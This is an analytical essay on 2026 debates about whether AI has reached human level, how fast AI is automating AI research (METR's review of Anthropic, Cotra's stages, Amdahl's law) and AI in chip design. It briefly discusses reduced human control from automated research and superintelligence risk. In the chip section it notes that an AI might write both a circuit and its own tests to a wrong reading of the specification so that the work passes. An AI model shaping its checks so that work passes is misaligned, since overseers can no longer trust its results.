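Long projects are hard to assess for a different reason. At the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 had a 50 per cent time horizon of 6.6 hours. On a success curve with *k* = 1, it would complete about 4 per cent of projects that take people a month (160 working hours). METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June ran from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, so it would complete from 7 to 63 per cent or more of them. These calculations extrapolate far beyond the tasks METR used, and people don't finish every month-long project either. Still, the objection was strong in February, and by the summer the evidence was too uncertain to support either side.

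Results on other demanding work are inconclusive. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. Without scores from people on the same tasks, we can't tell whether this seemingly low result is above or below human level.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Axios covered the release under the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

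Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on games that were not public, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's context. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark and gave only the higher score, noting in a footnote that it had changed two settings.

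The two settings affect what the model remembers. The standard software treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward notes of its choice. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. OpenAI had argued for both changes in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI objected that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

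For Astra, the software mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best result with the standard software. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8 came from the standard software, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7, which is still a very large improvement.

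ARC Prize uses the standard software to compare models and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The higher score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system as its developer built it.

Both scores depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so they are not simply the share of games solved. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. Humans can solve every game in the sense that some of the people who tried it succeeded, but OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Astra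 may therefore have beaten the average tester even with the standard software, with which it scored 62.7 per cent. However, that score comes from a different set of games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than on the public set.

ARC Prize accepts that Astra has passed human parity in action efficiency, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work.

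Marcus first called Astra "pretty impressive" and cited reports of a genuine advance, according to the forum user gleem, who quotes him in *On Progress Toward AGI*. He also felt vindicated, because Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. Forrester criticises him for moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but in this dispute he used ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. That is a fair complaint about the bet, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the definition Marcus helped to write.

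OpenAI's charter sets an economic test instead. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) noted that the game scores do not show whether Astra passes it, and that OpenAI had not reported a GDPval result for the model.

By the end of November there were newer models. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on a weekly ranking by user votes, lists GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. For web development, GPT-6.2 Astra had 1,761 points and GPT-6 Astra 1,764, a difference within the margin of error. These votes measure what users prefer, so they are poor evidence of whether models have reached human level. ARC-AGI-3 run with the Provider Adapter can't add much either, because a later model has almost no room to improve on 99.9 per cent.

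### Scoring the definitions

In a June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones tries to show which definitions could settle such disputes. The paper rates an example from each of several families of definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria. Competent people should be able to agree on the result of a test based on the definition. The definition should require breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or in conditions the system was not prepared for. It should say whether an AGI has to set its own goals. It should also say which people or other standard it uses for comparison. Finally, its rule should keep the same meaning over time. A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a positive verdict, who certifies it and who can revise it.

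The paper then applies the definitions to a typical claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks:

| Family | Testable | Broad | Clear on goals | Clear standard | Stable | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | yes, if the tasks are accepted |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided |
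| Levels of ability (Morris and colleagues) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | no |
| Psychological tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
| Efficiency of learning (ARC-AGI) | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
| Rejection of any single definition | low | – | – | – | – | gives no verdict |

The reference to a well-educated adult makes the claim sound demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, and the claim does not.

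Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and says that other people still need to test the method. Aguilera Briones also scored the definitions on the assumption that they would be used to reach a public verdict. Someone who wanted early warning of danger might accept more false alarms and judge the definitions differently.

The evidence is already out of date, since it comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025. For example, the verdict based on learning efficiency relied on a best competition result of 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI reports 95 per cent for Astra, though without the competition's limits on computing power. The high rating for testability is also doubtful in this case, because ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test can therefore only show that a system falls short.

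### Disagreements that a shared definition would leave

The main participants use very different standards, and Huang gave none:

| | Reference group | Task set | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | individual humans | cognitive tasks in several domains | "almost all", with no exact line | reached |
| Feser | none | forming concepts and propositions, reasoning | really having these capacities | not reached |
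| ARC Prize | humans | any skill a human can acquire | learning as efficiently as a human | not claimed |
| OpenAI's charter | humans | economically valuable work | outperforming humans at most of it | untested for Astra on GDPval |
| Marcus, in the definition he helped to write | a well-educated adult | tests of ten abilities | full marks | not reached |
| Huang | not stated | not stated | not stated | reached |

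People who agreed on a definition of human-level AI would still have factual disagreements, which better tests would reduce. If they used the definition of Chen and colleagues and agreed on a list of tasks, they would still have to find out whether AI can learn over several weeks and complete a whole project. If they used ARC Prize's definition, they would disagree about whether skill at closed games carries over to open-ended work. If they used OpenAI's, they would need evidence that AI could do most jobs.

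People who agree on a definition of human-level AI could still disagree about how to test for it. Those who accept the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, could disagree about whether Astra's notes count as long-term memory. Similarly, ARC Prize and OpenAI accept both scores but disagree about which test software is right. To avoid such disputes, people would have to agree before the test on which resources to allow.

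No amount of testing would settle Feser's disagreement, because he could accept that a machine did every task on the list as well as people do and still deny that it was intelligent.

### Whether the verdict matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that their argument about the danger of AI does not require deciding whether current systems are human-level. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and of steering events towards a goal.

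They are logically right. Their claim is about what would happen if someone built a much stronger system, so showing that Astra is above or below human level would neither prove nor refute it. Feser's objection matters to their claim only if a lack of understanding also limits what a machine can do. One of his readers points out that an AI able to develop technologies that wipe out humanity would matter just as much if it only simulated intelligence. In his post, Feser does not name any task that a simulation could never perform.

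Whether AI has already reached human level matters more for predictions about timing. Yudkowsky once suggested that AI might go from the level of an average person to Einstein's in a day. If Chen and colleagues are right, AI had reached the level of an ordinary person by February 2026, and no superintelligence had appeared nine months later. That would count against a very fast transition. If current models still lack a basic human ability such as learning on the job, the prediction has not yet had a fair test. The book's argument doesn't require such a fast transition, but a faster one would give people less warning.

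Yudkowsky and Soares also need their own standard, because "almost every" is as open to dispute in their definition as "almost all" is in the one from Nature. And some abilities matter far more to their argument than others. An AI that could do AI research without people might bring superintelligence much closer even if it could not learn an ordinary office job.

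## AI research as the defining task

People care whether AI is human-level mostly because they think such an AI could speed up AI research, transform the economy, form goals of its own, threaten human control or deserve moral consideration. These are separate thresholds, and AI could cross them years apart. An AI that halved the cost of office work might not threaten anyone, and many animals deserve moral consideration even though they can't do office work. While AI is far from all the thresholds, "human-level" is a useful label for them all. As AI gets closer, the gaps between them matter more, and a forecast for human-level AI becomes a poor way to predict when AI will cross any one of them.

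An AI may also cross a threshold without matching people at every skill they would use to reach it. The first chess programs to beat the best players probably had worse intuition than their opponents, but they made up for it by searching far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best humans had a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. An AI with poor judgement about which research ideas are promising might similarly make up for it by trying all of them, if each trial takes little compute. Poor judgement remains a serious handicap when each trial occupies thousands of chips for a month.

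### Why AI research

AI research gets the most attention because it produces better AI. A machine that harvests wheat twice as fast does not produce better harvesters, but an AI that finds a better way to train AI helps build a successor that may be better at finding such improvements. I. J. Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine relied on this loop.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The participants came from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They gave two reasons for concern about automated AI research: people would understand and control less of the process, and they would have less time to respond to new abilities. The participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme acceleration is, but they broadly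 agreed that it is possible.

Authors differ on what counts as AI research. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better hardware, as far as it improves AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, include research on safety and security. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, separates AI research from AI production, which covers everything physical needed to make and run AI. Under her definition, AI could do all AI research while people still built every chip.

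### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages of automation by imagining what would happen to a sector if all its human workers, or all its AI systems, disappeared. AI reaches adequacy when it can barely produce output without any humans. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing the humans would. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise output.

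Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters still need people to work with them. Chess is past supremacy, because a person working with a chess program can draw against another program only by deferring to their own program on every move.

Suppose a company's research output is 100 when people and AI work together, 75 without the people and 40 without the AI:

| Stage | Condition | Company |
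|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | output without people is above zero | passed, at 75 |
| Parity | output without people is higher than output without AI | passed, at 75 against 40 |
| Supremacy | output without people is higher than output with both | not passed, at 75 against 100 |

Removing the people cuts output by 25 per cent, and removing the AI cuts it by 60 per cent. These losses add up to only 85 per cent because each side can do some of the other's work. People alone would produce 40 per cent of the combined output and AI alone would produce 75 per cent, a total of 115 per cent. The losses would add up to 100 per cent only if these separate outputs did too. In farming, the losses add up to far more than 100 per cent. Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without machines, and they would fall by 100 per cent without people. Subtracting AI's contribution from 100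 per cent therefore does not show how much a company needs its staff.

Cotra had earlier proposed a single test for the "full automation of AI R&D". AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. She calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary", and later in the same post she words it as a drop of 25 per cent or less. The company in the example loses exactly 25 per cent, so it passes only under the second wording. Anyone who applies the test should report the estimated loss along with the verdict.

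Cotra describes the test as somewhat more demanding than parity, which is true of the company in the example but not in general, because the test ignores what would happen without the AI. If output were 100 with both people and AI, 80 without people and 90 without AI, the company would pass the test but fall short of parity. This could happen if computing power were so scarce that either the staff or the AI could keep the chips busy alone. Passing the test would then show that AI could replace the staff, but not that it had made research much faster.

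The test also needs to specify how long it lasts. A company might do well for a few weeks after firing its researchers, because experiments they had designed would still be running. When Cotra wrote the post, she thought AI agents left alone would probably get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. A month-long test could miss much of this decline, which a year-long test would catch.

Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely manage it, so people won't easily notice when AI reaches adequacy. She would not have been very surprised to learn that AI had already reached adequacy at AI research, and she expected it to do so within a couple of years. She thought parity might take another couple of years and supremacy less than a year after that, because at parity the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands.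 Two people who agreed with these estimates could still give dates several years apart for "automated AI research" if one meant adequacy and the other meant supremacy.

### How the slowest part limits the whole

AI could do most of a researcher's work very quickly and still speed up research only modestly, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them ten times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 9. With the other 10 hours, the project takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if the 90 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 10 hours, so it could never go more than ten times faster.

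In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 100 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic because people there could not review code as fast as the company's AI model, Claude, wrote it.

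A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, covers how such a bottleneck affects the amount of code produced. If non-coding work originally took half the time, and every piece of code still needed as much of it as before, faster coding could at most double the output of code. A larger increase would mean that people had changed how they worked. One participant describes a team that tests more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before, which shows why five times as much code need not mean five times as much progress. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

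Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Researchers might need less of the slow work if AI could replace careful planning with many cheap trials. They might also find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot do. Participants at the CSET workshop often talked past each other because they made different assumptions about this, and Toner and colleagues set out four of the resulting models:

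- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of research, and the gain in productivity rises from perhaps 20 per cent to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold.
- **Fizzle:** AI also does a growing share, but the research yields too little improvement to keep the process going, and abilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI automates some parts of research, such as writing code, and the remaining parts hold back the whole.
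- **Expanding pie:** research may go very fast, but people keep finding new contributions that only they can make.

Under Amdahl's law, AI can speed up research a thousandfold only if the work it cannot speed up is less than a thousandth of the original total. People who expect an explosion therefore have to assume that AI will take over almost every part of research, including the hardest to automate.

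### Anthropic's share of work and its pace

The best-known measure of automated AI research is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

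Anthropic used its own models to rate the work described in Slack messages and other internal records, and found that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced. A model that overrated its own contribution would raise the figure, but the same bias in both months could not easily explain such a large increase.

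The index does not measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else went at its old speed, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. But supervising Claude takes time, and AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but a newer and more independent measurement by METR is close to a doubling. METR examined the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure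 could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

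The estimate depends on the method and the models included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different analyses of the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the result to 1.4. Anthropic's technical report on its model Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. People outside the company could not have detected all the acceleration from the models on sale. METR also warned that the benchmarks consist of tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

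Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of what informed METR's conclusions, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of this evidence. METR's finding is still better evidence than a company's announcement, because METR chose its own conclusions and had the right to disclose whether they depended significantly on redacted information.

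The measurements bear on Anthropic's safety policy, which includes an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. After reading her colleagues' work, Cotra went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

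### What employees report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company. According to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's figures, 130 research staff answered a poll in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated about four times the usual output with Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls in October, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

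A twelvefold gain for individuals could in principle occur alongside a doubling for the company. By Amdahl's law, making about 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall speed. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for a company.

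METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, objecting to the size of the company's survey sample, the framing of its questions and how finely they distinguished between answers. It added that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed software developers down in some cases. Staff can report which tasks they give to AI, but they cannot directly observe how fast they would have worked without it.

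### Whether AI's share measures dependence

AI can do a large share of the work, or greatly speed it up, and still need people. Compilers, which translate programming languages into instructions for a computer, produce nearly all the world's machine code, and programmers would find it very hard to work without them. But if every programmer left, compilers would write no new software, so they have not brought programming to adequacy.

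METR's estimate gives a rough measure of how much Anthropic depends on AI. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without that help would be about 1.2, or 40 per cent lower. Removing all AI would probably slow Anthropic more, since it already used some AI in the earlier period. These figures don't measure how much the pace would fall if the staff left, but it would probably fall a great deal, because METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

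Chan and colleagues propose an experiment that would match Cotra's definitions much more closely. Researchers would give the same tasks to teams of people, AI systems working alone, and mixed teams with fixed rules for working together. If all three had the same time and computing power, their results would be a small-scale version of the 40, 75 and 100 in the earlier example, so one experiment could test for adequacy, parity and supremacy.

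Comparing AI-only teams with mixed teams of humans and AI would be hard to do well. Chan and colleagues note that skilled participants are expensive and that the result depends on how skilled they are. It would also depend on the choice of problems, since mixed teams have an advantage on vague, lengthy ones and AI-only teams on clearly defined ones. An AI-only team that won every day-long contest might still lose track of its work after a month. The results might therefore be a poor guide to a company's progress over a year, in which people have to coordinate many projects and decide which to abandon.

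Company records could show some of what the experiment would miss. Chan and colleagues list 14 metrics in total, including the number of AI researchers, how they spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. They do not expect any single metric to track automation perfectly. For example, computing's share of spending could rise because AI had replaced researchers or because chips had become more expensive. Toner and colleagues warn that employment figures may change too late, since a company could sideline its researchers before it stopped employing them.

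A list of permitted actions is more direct evidence because it shows where the company still requires a person, but it can't show whether that person adds anything. A company might keep requiring a human signature on every training run long after the humans had stopped finding mistakes, when the work would be no worse without them.

### Code, experiments and the choice of problem

AI research combines several kinds of work, and testers can score some of them separately. Toner and colleagues arrange them as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and at the top strategy and leadership, which includes choosing a direction for a whole research programme. When they published their report in January 2026, there were several benchmarks for engineering and a few for experiments, but they knew of none for ideas or strategy.

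AI has improved quickly at the simpler parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper's results does not involve deciding whether its question was worth asking. Anthropic also cautions that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

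According to gentic.news, Anthropic has tried to score part of that judgement by comparing the next step a model proposed in a research session with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Both results are evidence that AI can make useful choices within a project. Choosing the project is harder to score, because the researcher has to compare many possible questions and may not know for years whether the choice was right.

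In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which also concerns the lower levels of research ability. By the company's own measurements, the system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it works under human direction on problems that people have chosen. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment.

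An AI could complete all the engineering in a project and still fail to produce good research. Suppose AI agents wrote and ran the code for ten projects without a mistake, but experts rejected every result because the experiments could not answer the research questions. The agents would score very high on engineering and zero on acceptable research. Averaging the two scores would be misleading, as it is for any job in which every step has to succeed. AI could partly compensate by running many more experiments, but someone or something would still have to recognise the valuable results.

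### A disagreement that evidence may not settle

Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the argument between people who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau, because each side can explain evidence against its view. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect an explosion blame poor software tools and predict that AI will soon catch up. If AI automates more research tasks, those who expect an explosion see AI speeding up its own development, while those who expect a plateau reply that the remaining tasks are harder to define and check.

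METR's finding only partly settles this disagreement. It is evidence against the view that AI is too unreliable to speed up AI research much. However, a doubling is consistent with both the early stages of the explosion model and an Amdahl's law model in which AI can speed up 90 per cent of the work, which limits the overall speedup to tenfold. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information.

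Evidence about how the work that people still do is changing would be more informative. If AI takes over the choice of experiments and then the choice of research programmes, the limit that Amdahl's law places on acceleration will rise. If researchers spend more and more of their time on the same few decisions, or keep finding new work that AI can't do, the acceleration is more likely to level off. Records of how researchers spend their time could show this earlier than benchmark scores, but they might not show whether people stopped making a decision because AI had become good at it or because they were too rushed to check.

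### Whether success carries over to other work

An AI that automated AI research would not necessarily be human-level at anything else. AI research takes place mostly on computers, programs can often check the results of experiments, and AI companies have detailed records of how their staff do the work. Nursing, construction and diplomacy have none of these advantages to the same degree.

Some participants at the CSET workshop found it self-evident that an AI capable of advanced AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Others thought it would first need costly data from each new field. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to two questions: how many examples an AI needs to learn a new task, and how far it can replace real-world trial and error with simulations or automated experiments. A system that learns from few examples could move quickly from AI research to drug development,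 unless drug development required a long series of experiments, each depending on the result of the last.

Cotra expects the transfer to be fairly easy. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI systems with supremacy in AI research would probably be able to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than current systems need. This is plausible because more efficient learning is one of the goals of AI research. But AI could reach supremacy at improving benchmark scores without learning to use data that efficiently.

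Researchers can measure progress towards the transfer before AI research is automated. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI needs less data to learn new tasks as it takes over more of AI research. If successive models needed much less practice to learn unfamiliar office jobs, for example, Cotra's view would be more likely to be right. If they still needed as much practice even as their scores on AI research rose, large effects elsewhere could come well after AI companies are automated.

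## Chip engineering and the production of AI hardware

AI that could do all AI research would still run on chips that people design and manufacture. Chip engineering consists of at least six kinds of work. Architects decide what a chip should do and how to divide the work among its parts. Other engineers describe the circuits in code, such as Verilog, and verification engineers check that the code does what it should. Layout engineers decide where each component goes and how the wires run. Process engineers develop the manufacturing steps, and factory staff keep the machines producing good chips.

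| Stage | A correct result | How engineers check it | Rough time to feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | a plan that runs the intended programs fast enough, within limits on cost and power | performance simulations, then the finished chip | hours or days in simulation, over a year on the chip |
| Hardware description code | a circuit that behaves as the specification requires | simulation and mathematical proof | seconds to hours |
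| Verification | a list of all the faults | planted faults, and faults that turn up later | days, or over a year for a fault that reaches the chip |
| Physical layout | positions and wires that meet the limits on speed, power and area | analysis software | hours or days |
| Process engineering | manufacturing steps that give enough working chips | test wafers | weeks or months |
| Running the factory | a steady supply of good chips | measurements of machines and wafers | minutes for a machine fault, weeks for a finished wafer |

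An AI could be human-level at one stage of chip production and far below it at the next. In circuit design, it can try thousands of versions in a day and have a computer score each one. A process engineer who changes a manufacturing step may wait weeks for the result, so an AI in that job would get far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

### Writing and checking hardware code

Even a simple circuit can have too many possible inputs to test them all. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a billion per second would take about 585 years. Engineers therefore simulate a selection of inputs or use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a circuit has some property.

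In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) explains that a simulation covers only the inputs someone tried. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but only for the property someone wrote down and under the model's assumptions. For example, an instruction to "preserve throughput" could mean one transfer in every clock cycle or a certain average rate. An AI that picks the wrong meaning may write both the circuit and its tests to match that meaning, so the circuit will pass.

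Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 per cent of custom chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version and 75 per cent fell behind schedule. Participants reported these figures themselves, in a vendor-sponsored study. If they are roughly right, an AI could match human teams at delivering whole chips even if most of its first versions failed.

Most tests of AI in this field involve much smaller pieces of work. The two most widely used benchmarks, RTLLM and VerilogEval, have 50 and 156 problems respectively (*LLM-FSM*, 2026). A newer benchmark, CVDP, has 783 problems and includes debugging. According to *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026), VerilogEval checks the model's circuit by simulating it, while VeriThoughts formally checks that it is logically equivalent to a reference design. Some CVDP problems require the model to edit files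 and run tools, as an engineer would.

*NotSoTiny* (2025) argues that the existing benchmarks are too small and simple, that most of them check answers superficially, and that models may have been trained on the solutions. It cites consistently high pass rates as further evidence that the tasks are too easy.

Small models still do poorly on such tasks. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 50 tasks. Adding software to clean up, check and help repair the models' answers raised the share with valid syntax from 0 to 70 per cent, and 52 per cent passed simulation. Much of the improvement in syntax may come from the clean-up, since a starting score of zero suggests that the models weren't producing usable code files. The leading systems of 2026 are far larger, so these scores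 are a poor guide to their performance.

An AI's pass rate on small circuits is also a poor guide to its performance on whole chips. If a chip needed ten circuits and each independently had a 52 per cent chance of working, all ten would work about 0.14 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per circuit, the chance would be 82 per cent for ten circuits but only 36 per cent for fifty. Reliable checks greatly improve these odds, because engineers can discard faulty circuits that would otherwise end up in the chip and try again. With a 52 per cent chance at each attempt, an AI needs about two attempts per circuit on average.

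Amdahl's law applies to chip projects too, so faster coding shortens them only modestly. Wang reports that Synopsys, which sells chip design software, claims to have produced validated code up to 50 times faster on selected work. A project typically takes about 18 months from the first code to a working chip. If writing and validating code took 4.5 of those months, a 50-fold speed-up would shorten the project to about 13.6 months, only 1.3 times faster. Wang warns against comparing such claims between companies, because the tasks, starting points and standards for accepting results differ.

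### AlphaEvolve's circuit change

AI has already improved the code of a real AI chip. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer provides instructions, some initial code and an evaluator program that scores each new version. Language models then propose changes, and the system stores the best correct versions in a database, which it draws on for its next attempts.

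Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog code of an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices to remove unnecessary bits. Suppose, for example, that a circuit adds up four products of 8-bit numbers. The total is at most 4 × 255 × 255, or 260,100, which fits in 18 bits, so using 20 would waste two. AlphaEvolve's rewrite had to pass checks that the circuit still gave correct results, and Google included it in a forthcoming version of its AI chip, the TPU. By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) was describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs.

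Google's engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily, so AlphaEvolve outperformed them on one narrow task. But people chose the task, provided the evaluator and decided what the circuit had to compute. The result is therefore no evidence that AlphaEvolve could design a chip's architecture or notice that a specification was wrong.

### The dispute over chip placement

Experts have argued for years over whether a Google AI program, later named AlphaChip, beats people at physical chip layout. The program positions a chip's macros, large blocks such as memories. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early account of the method, stated that it took under 6 hours, while the strongest alternatives needed human experts and several weeks. In 2021, Google's researchers claimed in Nature that its layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all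 key metrics".

AlphaChip places macros one at a time on a grid, and other software then positions the smaller components. The program receives a score that estimates the quality of the layout, and it learns by trial and error to improve this score. The score is a cost, so lower is better:

cost = *W* + 0.5*D* + 0.5*C*

Here *W* is the length of the wires, *D* is how densely the components are packed, and *C* is how congested the wiring is. The real speed and power consumption are known only after other software has finished the layout.

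In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues published a replication that questioned Google's claims. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the replication had not tested the method described in *Nature*. They said it had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chips. It had also used 26 programs to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested the method on designs for older manufacturing technology. For one processor design, AlphaChip had needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it could produce in 6 hours with pre-training.

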